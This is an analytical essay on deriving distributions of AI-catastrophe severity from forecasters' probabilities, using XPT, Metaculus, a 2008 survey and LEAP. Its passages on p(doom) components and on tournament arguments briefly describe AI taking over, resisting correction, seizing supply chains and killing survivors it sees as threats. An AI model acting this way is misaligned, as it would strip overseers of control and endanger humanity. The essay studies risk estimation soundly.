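# Estimating how severe AI catastrophes might be from forecasters' probabilities

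## What economic models need and what forecasters are asked

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. No such disaster has happened, so there is no historical record for estimating how likely one is or how many people it would kill. Researchers instead run tournaments and surveys in which specialists and practised forecasters each state a probability. A few ask about disasters of different sizes, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills nearly everyone. Economists can turn the answers into a distribution of losses, which gives a probability for every possible death toll, and use it in models that weigh the danger against what AI may add to incomes and lifespans.

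Many existing models include only one disaster, human extinction, and give it a single probability. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but also creates a yearly risk of extinction. He tries values of 1% and 2% for that risk, which he calls "completely made up". In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a one-time extinction risk, set at 1% in the baseline. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe several routes to disaster, including an AI that is initially well aligned with human interests but later drifts away from them. They combine these routes into a single probability, p(doom), which covers both extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

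Growiec and Prettner illustrate several values of p(doom), including 0.38%. This was the median probability that superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that produced the forecast, report that the same group gave a 2.13% probability to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. A model in which extinction is the only bad outcome cannot include this second estimate.

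In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) treat the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, so if severity is held constant at extinction, only the probability is needed. But they reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of catastrophic hazards and found that some concern extinction, others concern a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and others leave the severity open. An economist who multiplies a published "existential risk" by the value of every human life may be using a probability that its author meant for a less severe outcome.

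### Severity and exceedance probability

Severity here means the share of the human population that an event kills, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceedance probability, S(x), is the probability of an event with severity x or more by a stated date. For example, S(0.1) for 2100 is the probability that some event kills at least a tenth of humanity by then. An event counts as a catastrophe if it kills at least that share within five years. S(1) is the probability of extinction. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, which out of eight billion is a severity above 0.999999, close enough to 1 to be treated as 1.

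Engineers have long described risk this way. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin with a list of everything that could go wrong, with a probability and an amount of damage for each scenario. They sort the list from the mildest scenario to the worst and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total beside each scenario is the chance of damage at least that bad. Plotted against damage, the totals form a descending staircase, and Kaplan and Garrick call a smooth line through it the risk curve.

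A forecaster who answers a question about a threshold gives the probability of exceeding it, which is one point on the curve, without listing scenarios. A question about any AI-caused event above a certain size already includes scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick added a category for these to answer critics of reactor safety studies, who objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. However, a forecaster's probability alone doesn't show which scenarios the forecaster had in mind, or how deadly they were.

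The probabilities are degrees of belief. Kaplan and Garrick suggest using a lottery to define what such a number means. Someone who gives an event a probability of 12% is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 120 or lower at random from a basket of 1,000. This comparison clarifies what the forecaster believes, but does not show that the belief is accurate.

An event that kills everyone also kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the exceedance probability S(1) cannot be larger than S(0.1) for the same cause and date. A forecaster whose answers break this rule has made a mistake. The difference, S(0.1) − S(1), is the probability of a partial catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors.

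For 2100, the median answers of the tournament's AI specialists were 12% for S(0.1) and 3% for S(1), which leaves 9% for catastrophes that some people survive. This subtraction is exact for one forecaster's answers but approximate for a group's medians, because the median of the differences need not equal the difference of the medians. The extinction ratio is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of a catastrophe, here 3/12 or 0.25. Because every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, this ratio means that if a catastrophe happens by 2100, the chance that humanity also goes extinct by then is one in four.

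The two answers, 12% and 3%, are consistent with the other three in four catastrophes all killing 11% of humanity, all killing 90%, or any mixture of the two. With eight billion people alive, a death toll of 11% would leave about seven billion survivors, and one of 90% would leave 800 million.

### Why the missing 9% matters to an economist

The simplest summary of a risk curve is expected mortality, the probability-weighted average share of the population killed, which equals the area under the exceedance curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives an example with two possible accidents. Each year, one that would kill 10 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and one that would kill 100 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Expected deaths are 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2 per year, and each accident contributes half.

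The same sum for the AI example is 3% × 1 + 9% × m, where m is the average share of humanity that a partial catastrophe kills. The forecasters supplied the 3% and the 9% but not m, which has to come from someone else.

| Where the 9% falls | Expected mortality | Probability of extinction | Average share surviving a partial catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at a death toll of 11% | 4.0% | 3% | 89% |
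| Evenly between 10% and 100% | 8.0% | 3% | 45% |
| All at a death toll of 90% | 11.1% | 3% | 10% |

Expected mortality nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, though the forecasts are identical. It could range from 3.9%, if every partial catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, to just under 12%, if every one kills almost everyone. These figures leave out disasters that kill less than a tenth. Such disasters could add almost nine percentage points, because the two answers are logically consistent with an 88% chance of losing just under a tenth of humanity, though hardly anyone would defend that extreme.

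For some purposes expected mortality is all an economist needs. A person who cares only about staying alive faces the same danger from a 1% chance that everyone dies as from the certainty that 1% of people, picked at random, will die. This is why Jones, in the 2025 paper, can draw on the experience of Covid-19, a pandemic with a mortality rate of around 0.3% for which the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output. It is also why the value of a statistical life applies. That value is the sum people or governments will pay to cut small risks of death, expressed per death avoided, and US agencies put it at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person. Applied in the same mechanical way to the table, the rule gives about $400,000 per person for the top row and $1.1 million for the bottom one. (A price derived from small risks is a shaky guide at 11%,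 so the gap between the two sums tells more than either sum alone.)

Kaplan and Garrick would object to using only the mean. They reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as equal whenever the products match. They define risk as the whole curve of probability against consequence, which the mean alone can't convey. The force of their objection here depends on whether anything is at stake beyond the number of deaths.

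An economist who values future generations needs S(1), the probability that everyone dies, separately from expected mortality, because the survivors of a catastrophe that kills 90% of humanity may have descendants, while extinction leaves none. In Jones's selfish baseline, which gives future people no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of a typical adult today, the figure rises to 29.5%. If extinction is the only disaster in a model, present and future lives are lost together, so a single probability can multiply both. A model that also includes partial catastrophes needs a different multiplier for each.

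Jones's weights set the value of all present lives at 1 and the value of the future generation at 2. If the partial catastrophes, which have a 9% probability, kill 11% of humanity, the expected loss is 0.04 for the living and 2 × 0.03 for the unborn, or 0.10 in all. If they kill 90%, it is 0.17. An economist with a one-disaster model has to choose between the 3% and 12% forecasts. Entering 3% gives 0.09, which is slightly too low if the partial catastrophes kill 11% and much too low if they kill 90%. Entering 12% gives 0.36, which is at least twice the expected loss in either case, because it counts every partial catastrophe as the end of all future generations.

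The clean split between present and future lives assumes that humanity recovers from anything short of extinction. A civilisation reduced to a tenth of its people might die out a century later, after the date in the forecasting question, or remain poor permanently. An economist who accepts these possibilities has to count part of the 9% as permanent loss, but can't determine how much from the forecasts.

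The economic damage to survivors depends on the partial catastrophes and on smaller disasters, since extinction leaves no survivors. Even a complete distribution of deaths is not enough to estimate this damage. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage at once, such as loss of life and loss of property, by turning the curve into a surface with a probability for each combination. Forecasts of deaths cover only one dimension of that surface, so an economist must assume how the number of people killed relates to the output that survivors lose. Permanent disempowerment is even harder to include. Growiec and Prettner count it as a form of doom, but it could in principle happen without killing anyone, and its severity measured in deaths would then be zero.

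### Three meanings of "calibrate"

Economists call the step from forecasts to model "calibration", a word that forecasters and statisticians use for other things.

In economics, calibrating a model means choosing parameter values that make it agree with data or with some accepted figure. Jones's 2025 paper calibrates its model by setting the value of a remaining life at 180 years of average consumption and the time before the risk materializes at ten years. Growiec and Prettner, in a section called "Calibrating p(doom)", describe the task as daunting. Their p(doom) is built from four probabilities: that AI able to replace all human labour arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it resists correction if a conflict appears later. They know of no expert estimates for these, so they pick values that reproduce various people's overall guesses. Deriving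 a severity distribution from forecasts is also calibration in this sense. The economist picks a family of curves and adjusts the parameters until the curve passes through 12% at a severity of 0.1 and 3% at a severity of 1. Two forecasts can determine at most two parameters, so the rest of the curve depends on which family the economist chose.

In forecasting, a person is well calibrated if the events she rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Fitting the curve doesn't involve this kind of calibration, but the curve's accuracy depends on it, because a curve can pass exactly through two bad forecasts. There is little evidence on how well calibrated the forecasters are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes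 by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%.

The four surprises show that both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but they are too few to measure calibration, which requires many forecasts at each level of confidence. The tournament provides no direct evidence that the groups' forecasts of catastrophe are also too low, because fast progress and mass death are separate questions. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk. The short-run record therefore gives little reason to prefer the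 specialists' 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

Statisticians also use "calibrate" to mean correcting judgments that are known to be biased. If events that a forecaster rated at 10% have happened 20% of the time, an analyst can treat her next 10% as 20%. This method needs a record of similar forecasts with known outcomes, which cannot exist for human extinction. An analyst could use a correction derived from forecasts on ordinary questions, assuming that people err in the same way about extinction. Any such correction would also change the extinction ratio, unless it multiplied the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by the same factor.

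## The extinction ratio in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 12% and 3% in the examples so far come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk generally. They gave probabilities for two sizes of disaster, by three dates and from several causes. An economist can therefore follow the extinction ratio from one date to the next and compare AI with nuclear war using the same superforecasters' answers.

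### How the participants made their forecasts

The tournament had four stages, and participants made their first forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. In the next stage, they merged each superforecaster group with a group of experts. The merged groups debated the questions again, and then everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the published medians are from the final stage, when participants had had months to persuade one another.

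*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The two groups' estimates therefore have to be kept separate, and the tournament has no single estimate of the extinction ratio. Participation was also uneven. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. A participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast on pandemics and finding that most other people's notes looked hasty.

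The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive written rationales and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. The second kind of bonus avoided a problem with ordinary tournaments, which reward accuracy only once the outcome is known. Few participants could wait until 2100 for their money, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or collect it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a report from shortly before the tournament, lists "slow accuracy feedback" among the reasons why ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly.

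For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave her own probability and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The closer her guesses were to their actual forecasts, the higher her score. The hope is that someone who predicts other people's views well also understands the question well. Hadshar mentions evidence that good reciprocal scorers are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead. The published medians summarise participants' own probabilities of extinction by 2100, which did not directly affect their scores.

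### The two questions

The organisers asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Hadshar summarises the condition for an AI-caused catastrophe, with the same three dates, as ">10% of humans die within 5 years".

The equivalent nuclear question is more detailed. It covers "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" that, within five years, kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. If the AI question follows the same pattern, deaths from several AI disasters within five years are added together, even if no single disaster kills more than 10% of humanity.

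Any AI-caused extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, so the extinction ratio for that date is a conditional probability. This is true even though the deaths in a catastrophe must occur within five years, while an extinction can take as long as the deadline allows. If AI killed exactly a tenth of the population every five years, just short of the threshold for a catastrophe, about a fifth of humanity would remain after 78 years, far above the 5,000 people below which humanity counts as extinct.

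The questions don't specify how directly AI has to be responsible. Participants worked in teams, whose write-ups of their main arguments mention AI starting a nuclear war, designing a pathogen or seizing control of supply chains. So at least some participants counted disasters that AI triggers but that kill people through an older technology.

### Medians and ratios

Eighty-eight superforecasters answered both AI questions. Thirty AI experts answered the catastrophe question, and 29 answered the extinction question. The table shows the medians Hadshar reports for each group and the ratios calculated from them.

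| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| **Superforecasters, extinction ratio** | **1%** | **4%** | **18%** |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| **AI experts, extinction ratio** | **6%** | **22%** | **25%** |

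The experts' probabilities are higher than the superforecasters' in every case, and the gap is proportionally wider for extinction than for catastrophe. For 2050, the experts' probability is about seven times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 37 times for extinction. For 2100, the factors are about six and eight, so the two groups' extinction ratios are fairly close.

Both groups' ratios rise with the date, so the numbers in the last column are too high for a nearer danger. The risk in Jones's 2025 model, for example, materializes after ten years. For a date in the mid-2030s, the superforecasters' ratio presumably lies between 1% and 4%, and the experts' between 6% and 22%. An economist who put the last column's 18% or 25% into such a model would give extinction a larger share of the danger than the group that supplied the number did.

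Deadlines explain part of the rise. If a disaster begins in 2029 and takes four years to kill everyone, it may count as a catastrophe by 2030, but it won't count as an extinction by then. The years just before the deadline, when a disaster can start but not finish in time, make up a larger share of a short window than of a long one.

The other likely reason is that participants expected AI to change. One team argued that narrow AI, built for limited tasks, could cause a catastrophe if militaries or operators of energy, food and financial systems relied on it. Arguments for extinction mostly involved much more capable AI, such as systems that can improve themselves, outwit their human opponents and invent new technologies. Someone who expects such systems only late in the century will think that an early AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors.

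The 2030 ratios deserve the least weight. The superforecasters' median probability by 2030 is one in a million for extinction and one in 10,000 for catastrophe. At that level, forecasters are mostly choosing how many zeros to include, and one zero more or less changes the ratio tenfold. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said in the same comments that researchers have hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities.

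Even for 2100, individual answers vary enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 participants' forecasts of AI extinction and converted them into yearly risks. Over the whole period to 2100, these amount to about one in a million at the 5th percentile, 1% at the median and 37% at the 95th. Grilo excluded seven answers of zero from these figures, six of them from superforecasters, and supposes they meant an astronomically low risk. Anyone who answers zero for extinction and above zero for catastrophe has an extinction ratio of zero. Perhaps few participants have a ratio close to 18% or 25%, since the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical participant's ratio.

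### The best reciprocal scorers

Hadshar also reports medians for the fifth of each group that scored highest at predicting other people's forecasts.

| Best reciprocal scorers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| 16 superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| **16 superforecasters, extinction ratio** | **10%** | **0.4%** | **4.8%** |
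| 5 AI experts, catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 5 AI experts, extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| **5 AI experts, extinction ratio** | **1%** | **16%** | **8%** |

For 2100, these ratios are about a quarter to a third of those for the full groups. Among superforecasters, the difference comes almost entirely from the extinction forecasts. The best scorers put the probability of a catastrophe at 1.82%, close to the full group's 2.13%, but their probability of extinction is less than a quarter of the full group's. A model that used only the catastrophe forecasts would therefore treat the two groups as nearly the same.

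The best scorers' ratio for 2030 is 10%, ten times higher than the ratio for all superforecasters, only because their median probability of catastrophe is ten times lower. Both groups gave the same one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

The expert rows come from only five people. The median of five answers is the third highest, so one person changing her answer could move it a lot, and it may be a different person's answer in each cell. The sequence of 1%, 16% and 8% is probably noise around a low number.

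The people who best predicted others' forecasts consider extinction a small part of the danger. An economist would have reason to prefer their ratios if skill at predicting others goes with accuracy on long-run questions, but the scores may not measure insight into AI. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

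The method may also penalise people with high estimates of the danger, whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Such errors lower their reciprocal scores, so they are less likely to be in the top fifth, and that group's estimates will tend to be lower as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on questions with known answers. The best scorers' ratios of 5% to 8% are a sensible low case for a sensitivity analysis, but the evidence is too weak for them to replace the full groups' figures.

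### The probability added after 2050

The forecasts for 2100 include the period before 2050, so subtracting the 2050 medians leaves the probability that the groups added for the second half of the century. For superforecasters, the differences are 2.13 − 0.73 = 1.40 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35 for extinction, a ratio of 25%. For experts, the differences are 12 − 5 = 7 points and 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 points, a ratio of 27%.

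| Probability added | Superforecasters' ratio | AI experts' ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 1% | 6% |
| From 2030 to 2050 | 4% | 23% |
| From 2050 to 2100 | 25% | 27% |

Seen this way, the two groups differ over the ratio mainly before 2050. The experts' ratio hardly changes after 2030, while the superforecasters' ratio jumps after 2050. The groups may agree that a catastrophe caused by very advanced AI would have about a one in four chance of killing everyone, but disagree about when such AI will exist and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. If so, economists could use a single ratio of about a quarter for advanced AI and vary only the probability of a catastrophe and the date such AI arrives.

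The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The same subtraction for the best reciprocal scorers also gives nearly identical ratios for superforecasters and experts, but both are about 6% instead of 25%. At least one of these matches must be partly due to chance, or to how people with high and low estimates are distributed across the subgroups.

Subtracting medians is also risky because the difference between two medians can be far from the median difference. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a second at 0.03% and 0.04%, and a third at 1% and 1.1%. The medians are 0.03% and 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters', and they differ by 0.35 percentage points. But the individual forecasts rise by 0.38, 0.01 and 0.1 points, so the median increase is 0.1. With the catastrophe figure unchanged, the ratio for the later period would be 7%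 instead of 25%. Anyone who has the individual forecasts, as Grilo did, can avoid this problem by subtracting for each person before taking the median.

Even for a single forecaster, the ratio for the later period is not quite a conditional probability. If AI kills half of humanity in 2048 and the survivors die out in 2060, the catastrophe counts in the first period and the extinction in the second. The later period's numerator may therefore include extinctions whose catastrophes are missing from its denominator. A forecaster who thinks collapse tends to be slow would get a ratio that is too high for the later period and too low for the earlier one.

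The superforecasters' low ratio for 2050 does not mean they believed that AI catastrophes generally leave survivors, because they gave extinction a much larger share of the risk they added for later years.

### Comparison with nuclear war

The superforecasters also answered both questions for other causes, which helps to show whether 18% is high. The table gives their medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ratio |
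|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Superforecasters think nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. AI makes up about a quarter of the sum of their median probabilities of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes, and about four fifths of the equivalent sum for extinction. These sums are crude because an AI that starts a nuclear war could be counted twice. If these forecasters are right, an economist who took a severity distribution from research on nuclear war and rescaled it to the probability of an AI catastrophe would put far too little weight on extinction.

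Experts show a similar contrast, though the nuclear and AI forecasts come from different people. The 13 nuclear experts gave medians of 8% for catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction, a ratio of 7%, compared with 25% for AI specialists on AI. The institute also surveyed 478 college graduates, whose nuclear medians of 10% and 2% give a ratio of 20%. Their median for extinction was 1% for both 2030 and 2050, which suggests that many of them were choosing among small whole percentages. That would keep the ratio high, because they would rarely consider an extinction probability below 1%.

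The participants' arguments may explain why superforecasters separated the two causes so sharply. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that a war between great powers would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Nuclear weapons would kill the people living there only if smoke from burning cities severely cooled the climate, and participants disagreed about whether this "nuclear winter" would happen even after a global war.

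Sceptics in the tournament doubted that an AI would bother to pursue the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable for them. One team compared remote tribes to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat, and argued that well over 5,000 people live in places where an AI would have to hunt them down. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Someone who accepts these arguments against extinction can still expect an AI to kill billions.

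Others replied that an AI could see any surviving humans as a threat to its existence, or could kill them unintentionally. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. In a scenario like that, remoteness offers no protection, and few outcomes fall between a mild disaster and a total one. Much of the disagreement about the extinction ratio is over whether AI would kill people by attacking them, which gets harder as the survivors become fewer and more scattered, or by changing the environment they all depend on.

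Expectations of more capable AI may not fully explain why the AI ratio rises with later dates, because the nuclear ratio rises too. Superforecasters' nuclear ratio goes from 0.2% for 2030 to 0.5% for 2050 and 2% for 2100, although nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and need no breakthrough to become dangerous. Some superforecasters may have expected larger arsenals later in the century. But people may also be more willing to give extinction a noticeable probability when the date is far away, whatever would cause it, and that would account for part of the rise in the AI ratio.

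### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and newer forecasts exist. Since the superforecasters' ratio depends so much on the date, it may also depend on how soon they expected powerful AI. Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same respondents without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar reports no matching forecast for catastrophes, so we can't tell how the assumption affects the extinction ratio. If the superforecasters'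 probability of a catastrophe rose by the same factor as their probability of extinction, the ratio would stay the same. If it only doubled, the ratio would rise from 18% to about 40%.

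## The extinction ratio in other surveys and on prediction platforms

The tournament's ratios for 2100, 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, come from one set of people in one year. Few other sources allow the same calculation, because it needs forecasts of both a catastrophe and extinction. A 2008 survey has both, as does the forecasting website Metaculus, although calculating the ratio from Metaculus requires combining answers to several questions. Other recent studies include forecasts only for smaller disasters, or use categories that aren't defined by death tolls.

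### A ratio of 100% in 2008

In July 2008, attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk answered an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers for eight causes, five of which appear below. About 6.7 billion people were alive then, so a billion deaths meant a severity of 0.15, a little above the tournament's threshold of a tenth. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of a billion deaths.

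| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

Participants thought superintelligent AI was far less likely than a pandemic or nuclear war to kill a million people, but more likely than either to kill everyone. The tournament's superforecasters also gave AI a much higher extinction ratio than nuclear war, 18% compared with 2%. AI therefore ranks above nuclear war in both sources, although the ratios differ greatly between them.

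The AI medians for more than a billion deaths and for extinction are equal, which could happen even if most participants saw some chance that AI would kill more than a billion people and leave survivors. Suppose one person gives 1% for a billion deaths and 0.1% for extinction, a second gives 5% for both, and a third gives 20% and 6%. Both medians are 5%, but the individual ratios are 10%, 100% and 30%. Round numbers make equal medians more likely, since someone who chooses among 1%, 5% and 10% has few ways to give two unlikely events different probabilities.

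If the 100% were right, an economist's assumptions about how losses are distributed below extinction would hardly matter. Extinction would contribute five percentage points to expected mortality. The other 5%, for disasters that kill between a million and a billion people, could add at most 0.75 points, because a billion deaths was only 15% of humanity. Expected mortality from disasters of a million deaths or more would therefore lie between 5% and 5.75%. With the tournament experts' 12% and 3%, it can lie anywhere from 3.9% to almost 12%.

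The survey is too weak to support this result. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking it "with a grain of salt" and don't state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, although some of these may have meant a probability of zero. If people who thought extinction impossible tended to leave that box empty, the median for extinction and the ratio are both too high. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk, and the question covered only superintelligent AI, whereas the tournament's covered AI of any kind.

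### Metaculus and its chain of conditional questions

Anyone can register on Metaculus and submit forecasts. For each question, the site publishes a median of users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. The site's Ragnarök series divides the danger from AI into a chain of three questions.

The chain begins with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which a user called Tamay posted in 2018. The fall must happen within five years, as in the tournament. Users then estimate the chance that an AI failure will be the cause if such a catastrophe occurs. Finally, in a question from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), they assume that an AI catastrophe has occurred and estimate the chance that it reduces the population by 95% or more. This larger fall can take up to 25 years.

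Multiplying the first two answers gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives the probability of one that reduces the human population by at least 95%. The third answer is therefore the ratio of these two probabilities, though for a threshold of 95% instead of extinction. Users state it directly, so nobody has to divide one tiny probability by another, as they would with the tournament's forecasts for 2030.

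The table compares the values on Tamay's question page in autumn 2024 with the latest ones. The bottom two rows are products of the rows above.

| Question | Autumn 2024 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% | 30% | 35% (November 2025) |
| AI is the cause, if it falls | 37% | 25% (June 2026) |
| The fall reaches 95%, if AI is the cause | 68% | 30% (June 2026) |
| **AI catastrophe** | **11%** | **9%** |
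| **AI catastrophe that removes at least 95%** | **7.5%** | **2.6%** |

The probability users gave to an AI catastrophe barely changed, but the share of catastrophes they expected to be nearly total fell by more than half. The median forecast of this share was 68% when 226 people had answered, 45% when 241 had, and 22% by August 2025. In June 2026, with 329 forecasters, it was 30%.

These swings look smaller when compared with the spread of forecasts. When the median was 45%, a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 13% and another quarter were at or above 86%. If some forecasters expect an AI catastrophe to be limited and others expect it to be nearly total, the median falls between the two groups, where there are few forecasts, and a handful of new or revised forecasts can move it a long way. An economist who enters 30% into a model is using a number that perhaps few Metaculus users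 would defend.

The date still makes a large difference. With the 2024 values, expected mortality from AI catastrophes is at least 7.5%, even if every partial catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity and every near-total one kills exactly 95%. With the latest values, the same assumptions give at least 3.1%. The upper limits are closer together, at 10.9% and 8.4%, because the probability of a catastrophe of any size changed little.

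The platform's scoring is another reason for caution. A user who wanted only a high score on the 95% question would do best to assume that many people survive an AI catastrophe, because otherwise few would be left to award the points. It is unclear how many users think this way. The score may matter little to them, because the question closes at the end of 2099 and most of them presumably expect to be dead by then.

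### From a 95% loss to extinction

If AI killed 95% of the world's eight billion people, 400 million would survive, roughly as many as lived in the Middle Ages. They could have descendants, so an economist who values future generations can't simply use the 30% as an extinction ratio.

To help with the conversion, Metaculus asks users for the chance that humanity dies out within 20 years of its population dropping below 400 million, if it drops that far by 2100. In November 2025 the median estimate from 44 forecasters was 22%. Multiplying 30% by 22% gives an extinction ratio of about 7%. This is well below the tournament's 18% and 25%, but close to the 5% and 8% of its best reciprocal scorers.

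In 2024 a user called lbiii posted the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which has the same threshold as the tournament's extinction question. In October 2025 the median of 76 forecasters was 2%. Dividing this by the 9% for an AI catastrophe is a more direct way to estimate the ratio, and it gives a different answer of 23%, which is between the ratios for the tournament's two main groups.

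The two routes give different chances that a near-total catastrophe ends in extinction. If 2.6% is the chance that AI removes at least 95% of humanity, and 2% is the chance that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people, then about three quarters of near-total AI catastrophes lead to extinction, compared with 22% by the other route. Part of the gap may be real. The 22% applies to a collapse from any cause, and an AI that had killed 95% of people on purpose might well try to kill the rest, while a virus or a war has no such aim. But the questions also attract different people, and users can answer one without answering the others, so the forecasts need not be consistent.

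Two of these forecasts clearly conflict. In November 2025, about 1,700 forecasters gave a median of 1% on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question posted in 2017. That covers extinction from every cause, yet it is half the 2% median that a much smaller group gave for AI alone. Both medians could be right only if humanity usually recovered after AI had reduced it to a few thousand people.

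Medians also don't reflect the views of a minority who are close to certain of disaster. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered the question about a population below 5,000, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. Half of the forecasts were at 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged more than 37%. An economist who used means instead of medians would get an extinction probability many times higher from the same forecasts.

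### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, so its forecasts are more than three years newer than the tournament's. The wave used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

Participants gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

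| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

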